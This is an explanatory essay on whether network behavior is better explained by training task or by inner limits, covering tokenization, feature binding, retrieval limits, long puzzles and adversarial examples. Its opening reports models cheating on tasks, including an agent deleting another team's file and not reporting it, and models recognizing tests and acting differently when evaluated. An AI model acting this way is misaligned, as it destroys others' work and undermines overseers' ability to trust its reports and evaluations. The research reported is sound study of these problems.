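The security company Gray Swan keeps the setting the same and changes the model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

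OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. According to Faisal, the highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. Claude Opus 5.5's rate, for example, was 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. So models with similar rates may not really differ, but chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

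If the environment is the prompt or the deployment setting, all these models were in the same environment, so something inside them must explain why they behaved differently. If the weights count as environment, the explanation lies outside the models, in what each company did in training. The measurements fit both descriptions. They also can't separate the effects of data, objective and architecture, because the models may differ in all three.

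There is also no general answer to whether the model or the setting matters more. One accepted cheat more than doubled cheating by gpt-5.6-luna and had no effect on Claude Opus 5.5. The answer depends partly on which settings a tester includes. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks may not carry over to tasks like those.

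### Models that can tell a test from real use

Testers use artificial scenarios to stand in for real work. This is reasonable if a model treats the two alike, but many models can tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

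The models relied partly on style. All of them judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in their judgments of real transcripts. Li and colleagues propose a correction for this.

A model that can answer the question when asked may not consider it during a task, or may not act on the answer. The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests. They could make it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on the models' behavior. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying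 Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work in which adding such remarks to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly.

A model's remarks about being tested are an unreliable guide to what it has detected. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula, applied to a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

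The effect could raise or lower a test score. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. This doubt could apply to Vaid's problems, since a task that no correct program can complete is rather unlike ordinary work.

A real project and a test that copies its files, tools and instructions are different environments for a model that detects the difference and acts on it, even if the tester regards them as the same. This problem also arises in Agre and Horswill's account of two robots that share a room but have different task environments. We can't fully describe the outer environment without knowing which differences the system responds to, and that depends on its weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined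 to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

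## When an explanation by training task says nothing

If researchers can decide what a model's environment was after seeing how the model behaves, they can explain any behavior as an adaptation to that environment. Biologists and psychologists argued about this problem long before anyone tried to explain language models by their training task.

### Adaptive stories in biology

The great dome of St. Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. A dome on arches can't avoid having spandrels, but each of the four at St. Mark's holds a mosaic that fits it so well that a visitor might think the builders made the triangles for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, used this example to criticize biologists who assume that natural selection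 shaped every feature of an animal for some purpose. A feature may be a by-product of how the animal is built, and finding a use for it doesn't explain where it came from.

Gould and Lewontin agreed that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but they objected to how their colleagues tested claims about it. In one of their examples, David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males behaved aggressively toward the dummy and, to a lesser degree, toward their mates. By the third time they had almost stopped. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals only while their mates can still be unfaithful. But the males might have recognized the dummy, and Barash could have checked this by showing it to other males for the first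 time after the eggs were laid.

Another team tried a similar experiment with eastern bluebirds, and the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that females might be scarcer in that species, so a male that drove his mate away would risk not finding another, and counted both results as consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin questioned the use of a theory that "cannot fail in careful study".

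Gould and Lewontin also describe a habit of blaming gaps in an adaptive explanation on ignorance of where the animal lives. In 1899 Alfred Russel Wallace argued that every detail of a land snail's color and form must be useful, because differences in habitat too slight for people to notice might matter to snails. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggested that a different mix of training documents might explain why GPT-4 did not do best at the most common shift cipher. Anyone with access to the training data could easily check their suggestion, unlike Wallace's. McCoy and colleagues also cite Gould and Lewontin's paper and accept that explanations by goals can mislead.

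### Priors chosen to fit the data

Psychologists had a similar dispute about Bayesian models of the mind. Such a model needs a prior, a likelihood and often a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis argued that researchers can adjust all three until the model fits the data.

One of their cases is the illusion that objects move more slowly when they are hard to see. In 2002, Yair Weiss and colleagues explained it by a prior expectation that things move slowly, which people rely on more when the evidence is poor. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers later found that fast objects often seem to move even faster in poor visibility. Two defenders of the model replied that it could fit such results with a prior that rises at high speeds.

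Penalty kicks in soccer are another case. Goalkeepers stop the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they usually jump early. One research team called jumping early optimal, because a goalkeeper may feel worse about a goal after standing still. Bowers and Davis find this explanation reasonable. But if goalkeepers had waited, the team could have called that optimal too, with a utility function that counted only goals.

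Suppose that people choose answer A over answer B three times out of four, and that their choices match the final odds of 3 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 90 with prior odds of 1 to 30 fits these choices exactly, but so does a ratio of 9 with prior odds of 1 to 3. Anyone free to choose both numbers can fit any result, so the result tests the explanation only when at least one of the numbers is set independently of the result.

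The "embers" experiments do well by this standard because McCoy and colleagues took their probabilities and frequencies from outside sources, which they could not adjust to fit GPT-4's answers.

Thomas Griffiths, who later worked on those experiments, had answered Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012). He and his colleagues distinguish a model of one phenomenon, which evidence can refute, from a framework for building models, which evidence can't refute, and they count evolution by natural selection as a framework. A framework can still be unproductive if its models need constant patching and rarely lead to new predictions that succeed. They add that the content of a Bayesian model is a claim about which problem people are solving. In one study they cite, researchers measured how various everyday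 quantities are distributed and then derived what people should guess about them.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, accepted productivity as the right test but doubted that we can infer from a good fit which problem people are solving, since a different prior and likelihood might fit equally well. They wanted new predictions and fair comparisons with rival theories, and thought that Bayesian researchers seldom provided either. The two sides largely agreed on the standard but disagreed about how often anyone had met it.

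A year earlier, Matt Jones and Bradley Love had criticized what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, the practice of explaining the mind from its environment with little attention to its mechanisms. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that the criticism would be a necessary corrective if such fundamentalists existed, but that they don't. They seem to have dismissed the criticism too quickly, since Anderson had written, as Bowers and Davis point out, that a rational theory focuses on "what is outside the head rather than what is inside".

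### Simon on rational analysis

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Herbert Simon, Anderson's colleague at Carnegie Mellon University, argued against relying on rational analysis. He wrote that the shape of a gelatin dessert depends on the mold, not on the properties of gelatin. If people adapted to their environments as perfectly as gelatin adapts to a mold, psychologists would only have to study environments.

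Simon used the ant on the beach to explain behavior by the environment, but he also showed where such explanations fail. A book on optimal nutrition is not enough to predict what a good cook will serve tonight. We would also have to know what is in the refrigerator and which recipes the cook likes. Simon called such facts side conditions, and they include a person's goals, knowledge, ways of finding new options, and limits of memory and calculation. In his view, the predictions of an optimizing theory depend on these conditions as much as on the assumption that people optimize. Once researchers have the side conditions right, they can usually just assume that people look for a satisfactory answer. They can discover those conditions only by studying behavior.

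His argument applies to networks with little change. For example, the prediction about rare ciphers depended on how many examples a learner needs, and Claude 3 apparently needed fewer than McCoy and colleagues had assumed.

McCoy and colleagues count the architecture as part of the problem that a model has to solve, which makes their approach more realistic but also harder to refute. Their full list of embers includes sensitivity to tokenization, which they discuss under architecture, and they suggest that the large effect of prompting techniques could be viewed as another. If features of the inner environment count as part of the problem, we can no longer tell from "the problem explains the behavior" which side of Simon's interface the explanation is on.

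### Changing the task and training again

Researchers who study networks have some advantages over those who study bluebirds or goalkeepers. The developers wrote the objective as a formula, and anyone with the training data can count what is in it. Researchers can also change the task and retrain the network. Biologists can rarely rerun evolution, except with fast-breeding organisms such as bacteria.

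Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind by moving the coin in some of the CoinRun training levels. If the original agent ran past the coin only because its training never penalized this, the new levels should have corrected the habit. If the network couldn't recognize a coin, the new levels should have made little difference. The retrained agents did improve, which supports the explanation by task, but that explanation had not predicted how many altered levels would be enough.

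Wurgaft and colleagues tested a more exact prediction of how much longer memorization would take to become dominant as the number of urns grew. The direction was right, but the last two points missed the predicted curve. The researchers blamed the learning rate, much as the bluebird team blamed a shortage of females. Unlike the bluebird explanation, this one can be tested by retraining the networks with another learning rate.

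Retraining can also show that an explanation by training task leaves out part of what a network does. For example, the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on complex cellular automata used older rows that the task didn't require, probably because the networks had more weights than they needed.

McCoy and colleagues tested finished models and didn't retrain any, but it would be simple to design a retraining test of their claim about rare tasks. In web text, a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2. One could train two small models from the same starting weights, one on ordinary text and one on text with the two shifts' frequencies swapped. If frequency explains the difference in accuracy, the second model should be better at a shift of 2.

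A plausible rival explanation is that a shift of 13 is easier to learn even at the same frequency, because it is its own inverse and every example of encoding with it is also an example of decoding. A third model, trained on equal numbers of examples of both shifts, would show how much this matters. The small models would need enough examples to learn ciphers at all, and the result might not carry over to a model the size of GPT-4, which only OpenAI could retrain.

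### Models with several training stages

Most language models go through more than one stage of training, so a researcher explaining a model's behavior still has some freedom to choose which objective to cite, even when each objective is written down. For example, McCoy and colleagues counted both o1's improvement and its remaining sensitivity to probability as consistent with the teleological approach.

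Other results would have been easy to explain as well:

| Result for o1 | Available explanation |
|---|---|
| Better scores, still sensitive to probability (the actual result) | Both stages affected the model |
| Better scores, no longer sensitive | Training for reasoning outweighed text prediction |
| No better, still sensitive | Text prediction outweighed training for reasoning |
| Better at improbable answers than at probable ones | None from these two stages |

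The approach does rule out models that favor improbable answers, since neither stage trains them to do so. But hardly anyone would have expected them to, so the fact that they don't is weak support for the approach.

McCoy and colleagues treated common and rare tasks more rigorously. The harder versions they added for o1 could have shown no difference between common and rare tasks, but they did show one. The evidence from the length of o1's reasoning is less convincing, because rare variants took far more tokens on only two of the five tasks, and the argument gave no basis for predicting which two.

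The difficulty with several stages is that nobody knows in advance how much each one contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that text prediction alone would produce a gap of 40 points between probable and improbable answers, and that training for reasoning alone would produce none. If *w* is the share of influence that text prediction keeps, then

gap = 40*w*

A gap of 30 points gives *w* = 0.75, and a gap of 10 gives *w* = 0.25. Any gap from 0 to 40 fits some value of *w*, so a single measurement in that range doesn't test the explanation. Each additional stage adds another unknown share.

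A developer could do better by saving copies of the model during the reasoning stage. Researchers could measure how quickly the gap shrank across the early copies and use that to predict the gap in later ones. They could also repeat the stage with more tasks that have improbable answers, which should shrink the gap faster. Outsiders couldn't do either with o1. As far as McCoy and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's documentation didn't even mention that the company had trained o1 on next-word prediction, although this is a safe assumption.

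### What makes an explanation by task informative

Researchers need to specify the task before they see the results. For a model with several stages, they need to say which stage should produce which effect, and roughly how strong each effect should be. They should also say how they will choose their tests. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* criticizes Bayesian psychology for how it selects both tasks and models. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that the models would sometimes get wrong. That is a reasonable way to show that some cases are harder than others, but it doesn't show how large the effects are in everyday use.

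The explanation also needs a rival task that predicts something different. Sensitivity to probability does little to test the explanation, because other ways of modeling text would probably produce it too. Language models' inability to change text they have already produced, which McCoy and colleagues also attribute to the training task, is more useful. A model trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage should have less trouble with this, so comparing it with a next-word predictor trained on the same text could separate the effects of the two objectives.

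Finally, researchers have to state which inner limits they assume, preferably with numbers from other experiments. Simon gives an example from human memory. Experiments had shown that people keep material in short-term memory for about 2,000 milliseconds without rehearsing it, need about 300 to retrieve a familiar chunk from long-term memory, and need about 80 to pronounce a syllable. If *C* is the number of chunks and *S* the number of syllables in the longest list a person can repeat, then

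2,000 = 300*C* + 80*S*

People should therefore manage about five familiar words of one syllable but fewer than four words of three syllables. If someone could reliably repeat nine long words, that would be evidence against the law, and its supporters couldn't change the 300 or the 80 without contradicting the earlier experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted β, which sets how heavily complexity counts against a solution, separately for each task and network size, so it doesn't yet have this kind of support from other experiments. It would if a value fitted on the urn task also predicted how networks of the same size learn regression.

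## What failures under stress reveal about a network

Simon expected a system to show its inner structure when a task demands more than it can do, as an overloaded bridge does when it gives way at a weld. Researchers have overloaded networks with long puzzles, crowded pictures and odd questions about spelling. But unlike a bridge, which is built to carry loads, a network may fail at a task because its training never prepared it for anything similar. Such a failure is evidence about the training, not about what the network could have learned.

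### Three diagnoses and how to test them

A failure can have at least three causes. The task may differ from the training task, so habits that worked in training now produce wrong answers. The architecture may be unable to do the task, or the network may be too small. Or the network may have learned a shortcut, a rule that gave the right answers in training for the wrong reason, like going right in CoinRun.

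Wrong answers alone rarely show which cause produced them. Researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether accuracy changes.

| Diagnosis | Change that should matter | Change that should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the training task | Making the correct answer more probable as text, at the same difficulty | Making the task harder, at the same probability |
| Limit of architecture or capacity | Making the task smaller, changing the tokenization, or supplying a tool or more reasoning steps | Retraining on failing cases, then testing on new ones |
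| Learned shortcut | Retraining on cases where the shortcut gives a wrong answer | Making the task smaller while the shortcut still gives a wrong answer |

The causes can also combine. For example, GPT-4's bias toward probable text changed its answers only where it decoded imperfectly. Extra reasoning can also worsen performance, so a test that adds it may miss a real limit. Ku and colleagues describe tasks, such as recognizing faces and learning categories with exceptions, on which both people and language models do worse after reasoning in words.

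### Counting the letters in a word

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is tokenization. A separate program divides text into tokens and replaces each with a number, so the model never receives the letters.

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) reports that GPT-4 made mistakes on words of three to ten letters even when it reasoned step by step, although a network with so many layers should be able to count to ten. The paper varied the tokenization by writing strings in four formats. It concludes that tokenization can prevent even a model that counts perfectly from answering correctly.

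This is not a strict limit, however. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens. If the tokens are "straw" and "berry", the model needs to know only that the first contains one r and the second two. For 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, the complete table would have 2.6 million entries, few compared with billions of weights. Tokenization makes the task depend on these counts, but the model has to learn them from text, and people seldom write down how many r's a fragment contains. Training on spelled-out words might therefore fix the failure without changing the tokens.

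Tokenization doesn't explain every mistake either. GPT-4 counted 30 letters far more accurately than 29, though the two tasks are almost equally hard, which suggests that the difference comes from the training task. Other models seem to use something like a shortcut. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and found accuracy close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", which is often right for a letter picked from an ordinary word. The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

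Those small models date from 2024. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), language models could not count the r's in "strawberry" "until recently", which suggests the leading models now can.

### Many objects in one picture

A picture of a red square and a green circle contains the same colors and shapes as a picture of a green square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a system has to connect each color with the right shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. People solve it by attending to one object at a time, but when they have to answer quickly, they sometimes report a red square in the second picture.

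*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on a standard search task from psychology. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, the models always detected it, even among 50 others. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. In these harder pictures, the target shared each of its features with other objects. Crowding alone can't explain the drop in accuracy, since the easy pictures were just as crowded.

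The models also counted well up to about five objects but did much worse with six or more. People have a similar limit when they estimate a number at a glance. Accuracy was highest when every object had its own color and shape, and lowest when all the objects were identical. Four image generators had about the same limit when Campbell and colleagues asked them to draw a given number of animals or foods.

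In a third test, the models had to describe whole scenes. Campbell and colleagues counted the groups of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A system that mixes up features might report a yellow X here. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most such groups.

Campbell and colleagues tested whether these confusions also impair reasoning with a visual analogy problem involving three pairs of shapes. They showed the pairs either in one picture or in three separate pictures, so that only the number of objects per picture changed. With separate pictures, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 85 to 100 percent at naming all the features and from 91 to 99 percent on the analogy. Gemini Ultra 1.5 named every feature correctly either way but solved only 56 percent of the analogies with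 one picture and 60 percent with three, so its difficulty with analogies evidently had some other cause.

Writing out steps did not remove the limit. In the search and counting tasks, the prompts already included an instruction to describe each object before answering. Perhaps the features had become mixed up before the models began to write.

Campbell and colleagues think the confusion reveals how the models represent objects. With eight colors and eight shapes, a network could have 64 separate representations, one for each combination, and it would never mix them up. Or it could have 16, one for each color and one for each shape, and combine them as needed. The second scheme lets a network apply what it learns about red triangles to other red things, but it also allows the features of different objects to get confused. The mistakes therefore suggest that the models use shared representations.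 Campbell and colleagues expect, though they did not test it, that fine-tuning on crowded scenes would fix the mistakes only by replacing shared representations with separate ones, which would make the models generalize worse.

Binding errors fit Simon's claim best of the failures considered here, because their pattern under load points to a particular inner organization. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) supports this with evidence from inside vision-language models. It found that the models keep track of objects by their positions, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. People also make these errors when they are in a hurry, so the limit may not be specific to neural networks.

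Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) states that vision-language models still bind features markedly worse than the brain, but the studies it cites for this appeared between 2022 and 2025. The problem clearly persisted in later models, but how badly it affects the newest ones is uncertain.

### A proven limit that explains few failures

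Many search systems use a network to turn each document into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and each query into another. They return the *k* documents whose vectors best match the query's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on such systems. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, some query must return exactly that set, and that the right documents must score at least 2γ higher than the rest. Then

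number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*

The proof relies on the fact that two queries that return different sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of length-1 vectors can be that far from one another. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, each vector needs at least 12 numbers to make every possible pair of documents returnable, and at least 3,296 to do the same for every possible set of 1,000. The largest vectors used in research have about 4,096.

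Weller and colleagues wrote a simple test called LIMIT to see whether this matters in practice. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Every query has two right answers, and together the queries cover nearly every possible pair among 46 of the people. The best single-vector models struggled to get even 20 percent of the right documents into their top 100 results.

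At first, this looks like a clear architectural limit. Fine-tuning one model on similar queries raised the share of correct documents it placed in the top ten from almost zero to at most 2.8 percent, so unfamiliar material was not the main problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read the 46 documents and all the queries together, answered every query correctly.

But vector size can't be the explanation. For pairs drawn from 46 documents, the formula requires only three numbers per vector. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a network, 12 numbers were enough, and the models they tested had 1,024 to 4,096. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) also proves that the vector size needed to separate right from wrong documents almost as well as possible grows only with the logarithm of the number of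 documents.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the failure to the networks that turn queries into vectors. They kept the document vectors fixed and calculated that the best possible vector for each query would return more than 95 percent of the right documents on nearly all of 20 datasets. The networks rarely got above 50 percent on new queries. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, one of them answered its training queries perfectly but found only 7 percent of the right documents for new ones. A model with a separate vector for each token found 99.8 percent.

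The training queries were therefore informative enough for a learner with a suitable inductive bias, and the single-vector design could represent the answers, so the failure was in the learning. Diagnosing an "architectural limit" requires distinguishing what a network can represent from what training can find.

Wikum and colleagues proved that the two can differ enormously. In their task, the right documents depend on whether certain keywords occur an even or an odd number of times, so changing one word can change the whole answer. A small network could do the task perfectly. But a learner that sees only averages over the training data, as gradient-based training roughly does, would need exponentially many such averages to do better than chance. An algorithm that can examine individual examples solves it quickly. Wikum and colleagues call the task contrived and accept that better training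 methods might close the gap on real data.

Single-vector models still have trouble of this kind in 2026, and the vectors themselves may sometimes be the cause. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed tasks for which a single vector must be exponentially large while a set of vectors can stay small. On a benchmark based on these tasks, leading single-vector models did poorly and gained little from fine-tuning, while multi-vector models improved substantially.

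### One pass, written steps and long puzzles

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive operations before it produces a token. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass, at limited numerical precision, can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can. If standard assumptions about circuits hold, a single pass can't do some tasks in which many steps depend on one another, however much the network is trained. One such task is following a ball through an arbitrarily long series of swaps among five cups.

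Written reasoning can get a model past the limit on what it can compute in one pass, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. A model tracking a ball through a series of swaps can write down the ball's position after each one, so it has to work out only one swap at a time. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) cites proofs that a chain of thought increases what a transformer can compute. With unlimited steps and precision, suitable weights exist for any of the step-by-step tasks the paper studies. So if a model still fails when it has plenty of room to write, the one-pass limit doesn't fully explain the failure.

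Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported a failure of this type. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size, often around eight disks, accuracy fell almost to zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had many tokens left.

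Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. In one puzzle, several pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models scored zero on those versions. Models also sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions.

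Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Output length doesn't explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi well either. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. The models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255.

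The two sides' most informative experiments are compatible. Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, and the collapse still came at about the same size. Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, and the models succeeded. This suggests that the difficulty lay mostly in carrying out a long procedure without a mistake. GPT-4o had a similar problem with ciphers, since the programs it wrote worked even when its own answers were wrong. However, programs for the Tower of Hanoi are very common, so the models may have remembered one.

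Training data may also matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river puzzles are rare on the web. They could have tested this by fine-tuning an open model on such puzzles and then giving it new ones.

A sudden collapse doesn't require anything inside the model to break suddenly. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in attention add up over a long task until they push the model toward a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two fitted numbers: *r*, a rate of noise, and *q*, the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

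accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. If *c* is the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi and *r* is 0.000062, an invented value, the formula gives:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 63% |
| 8 | 255 | 22% |
| 9 | 511 | 6% |

The noise is the same in every row. Accuracy falls so quickly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

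Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. The formula fitted many of the results very well but failed completely in one case. Raju and Netrapalli did not examine the models' internal activity, so a good fit is only indirect evidence that attention causes the errors.

Later models still had this weakness in early 2026. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two frontier models became much less accurate on problems with many dependent steps, and that letting them run code greatly reduced the loss. Most practical work allows such tools, so the failure matters more to people studying how the models work than to users.

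### Pictures altered to fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A picture of a dog may look the same to people after the change, but an image classifier labels it a cat. This seems like a defect in the network that appears only under an unusual kind of stress.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because images contain patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network to predict labels as accurately as possible encourages it to use them.

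Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a new network on altered pictures with "wrong" labels. If an altered dog picture fooled a classifier into answering "cat", they labeled it a cat. To a person, these labels look like mistakes, because only the fragile patterns match them. The new network still classified ordinary, unaltered pictures well, so the fragile patterns must carry real information about cats and dogs. They also made a training set that kept only the sturdier patterns. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way were considerably harder to fool.

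If this account is right, the failure reveals more about the pictures than about the network, much as a bend in the ant's path reveals a pebble. The network has adapted to its training task, and it fails because that task rewards using patterns that people want it to ignore. Changing the training data reduces this mismatch.

Other researchers doubt that the account covers every case. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile patterns are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which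 exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

Showing the same altered picture to several networks trained separately on the same data can help distinguish the two kinds of example. The picture should fool most of the networks if it exploits a pattern in the data, but mainly one if it exploits a blind spot in that network's weights. This test is imperfect because networks with the same architecture might share a blind spot. The relabeling experiment is stronger evidence, since the new network could learn about real cats only if the altered pictures contained something true about them. Both kinds of example still occurred in image classifiers in 2026, and researchers were still working out how to separate them.

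### Which limits recur across tasks

Simon trusted his short list of human limits because the same limits appeared in very different tasks. A limit that appears in only one test may be a peculiarity of that test.

By this standard, the confusion of features is the most convincing limit, because it appears in searching, counting, describing and comparing, and in models from several companies. Tokenization causes trouble mainly in tasks that depend on spelling. The limit on vector size applies whenever one vector has to represent a whole document, but real systems rarely come close to it. The one-pass limit is the most general, since it holds for every transformer of fixed depth, but it stops mattering for many tasks once a model can write out its steps.

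Errors also accumulate across many tasks in nearly the same mathematical form. But *r* and *q* vary with the model and the prompt, so they are not constants like Simon's figures for human memory. Raju and Netrapalli reduced the error rate by rewording prompts.

Human limits also stay much the same from one generation to the next, whereas engineers can give the next model more layers, different tokens or several vectors per document. A measured limit therefore applies to a particular model under particular conditions. Giving that model a tool for running code improves its scores on long puzzles but not its ability to carry out the moves unaided, just as a notepad doesn't improve a person's short-term memory.

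## Whether more capable networks become more alike inside

Vision-language models from several companies mix up the features of crowded objects in the same way, which suggests that they may also organize information similarly. If capable networks do become alike inside, researchers could learn about many of them by studying one. The theorems about hard tasks predict this similarity only under conditions that nobody has checked in large networks. Other researchers have measured the similarity directly, and since 2024 they have argued mostly about what the scores mean.

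### Scoring the likeness of two representations

One network may represent a picture with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and no number in the first has to correspond to any number in the second. Researchers therefore compare how each network arranges a whole set of inputs. For the mutual nearest-neighbor score, they find the *k* inputs that each network places closest to a given input, and count how many the two lists have in common. Here is an invented example with six pictures and *k* = 2:

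| Picture | Nearest two in network A | Nearest two in network B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 |
| Car | bus, boat | bus, horse | 1 |
| Bus | car, boat | car, boat | 2 |
| Boat | car, bus | bus, car | 2 |

The networks share 9 of 12 neighbors, so the score is 0.75. They differ mainly on the horse, which network B groups with things people ride. Two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, or 0.4 here, where *n* is the number of inputs. The score depends only on which inputs are neighbors, so doubling every distance in one network would not change it.

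Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, calculates how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then measures how well the two networks' similarity values match, much as a correlation would. Researchers call it a global measure because it also counts pairs that are far apart.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality", whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things; here the shadows are data such as pictures and sentences.

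Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. The models that did well on a wide range of new visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly. The researchers then gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They scored each pair of models by the average share of an item's 10 nearest neighbors that both models had in common. Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect match is 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

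They also gave a mathematical argument about an idealized learner that represents two things as similar if they often occur together. Apart from a constant, it gives *a* and *b* the similarity

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

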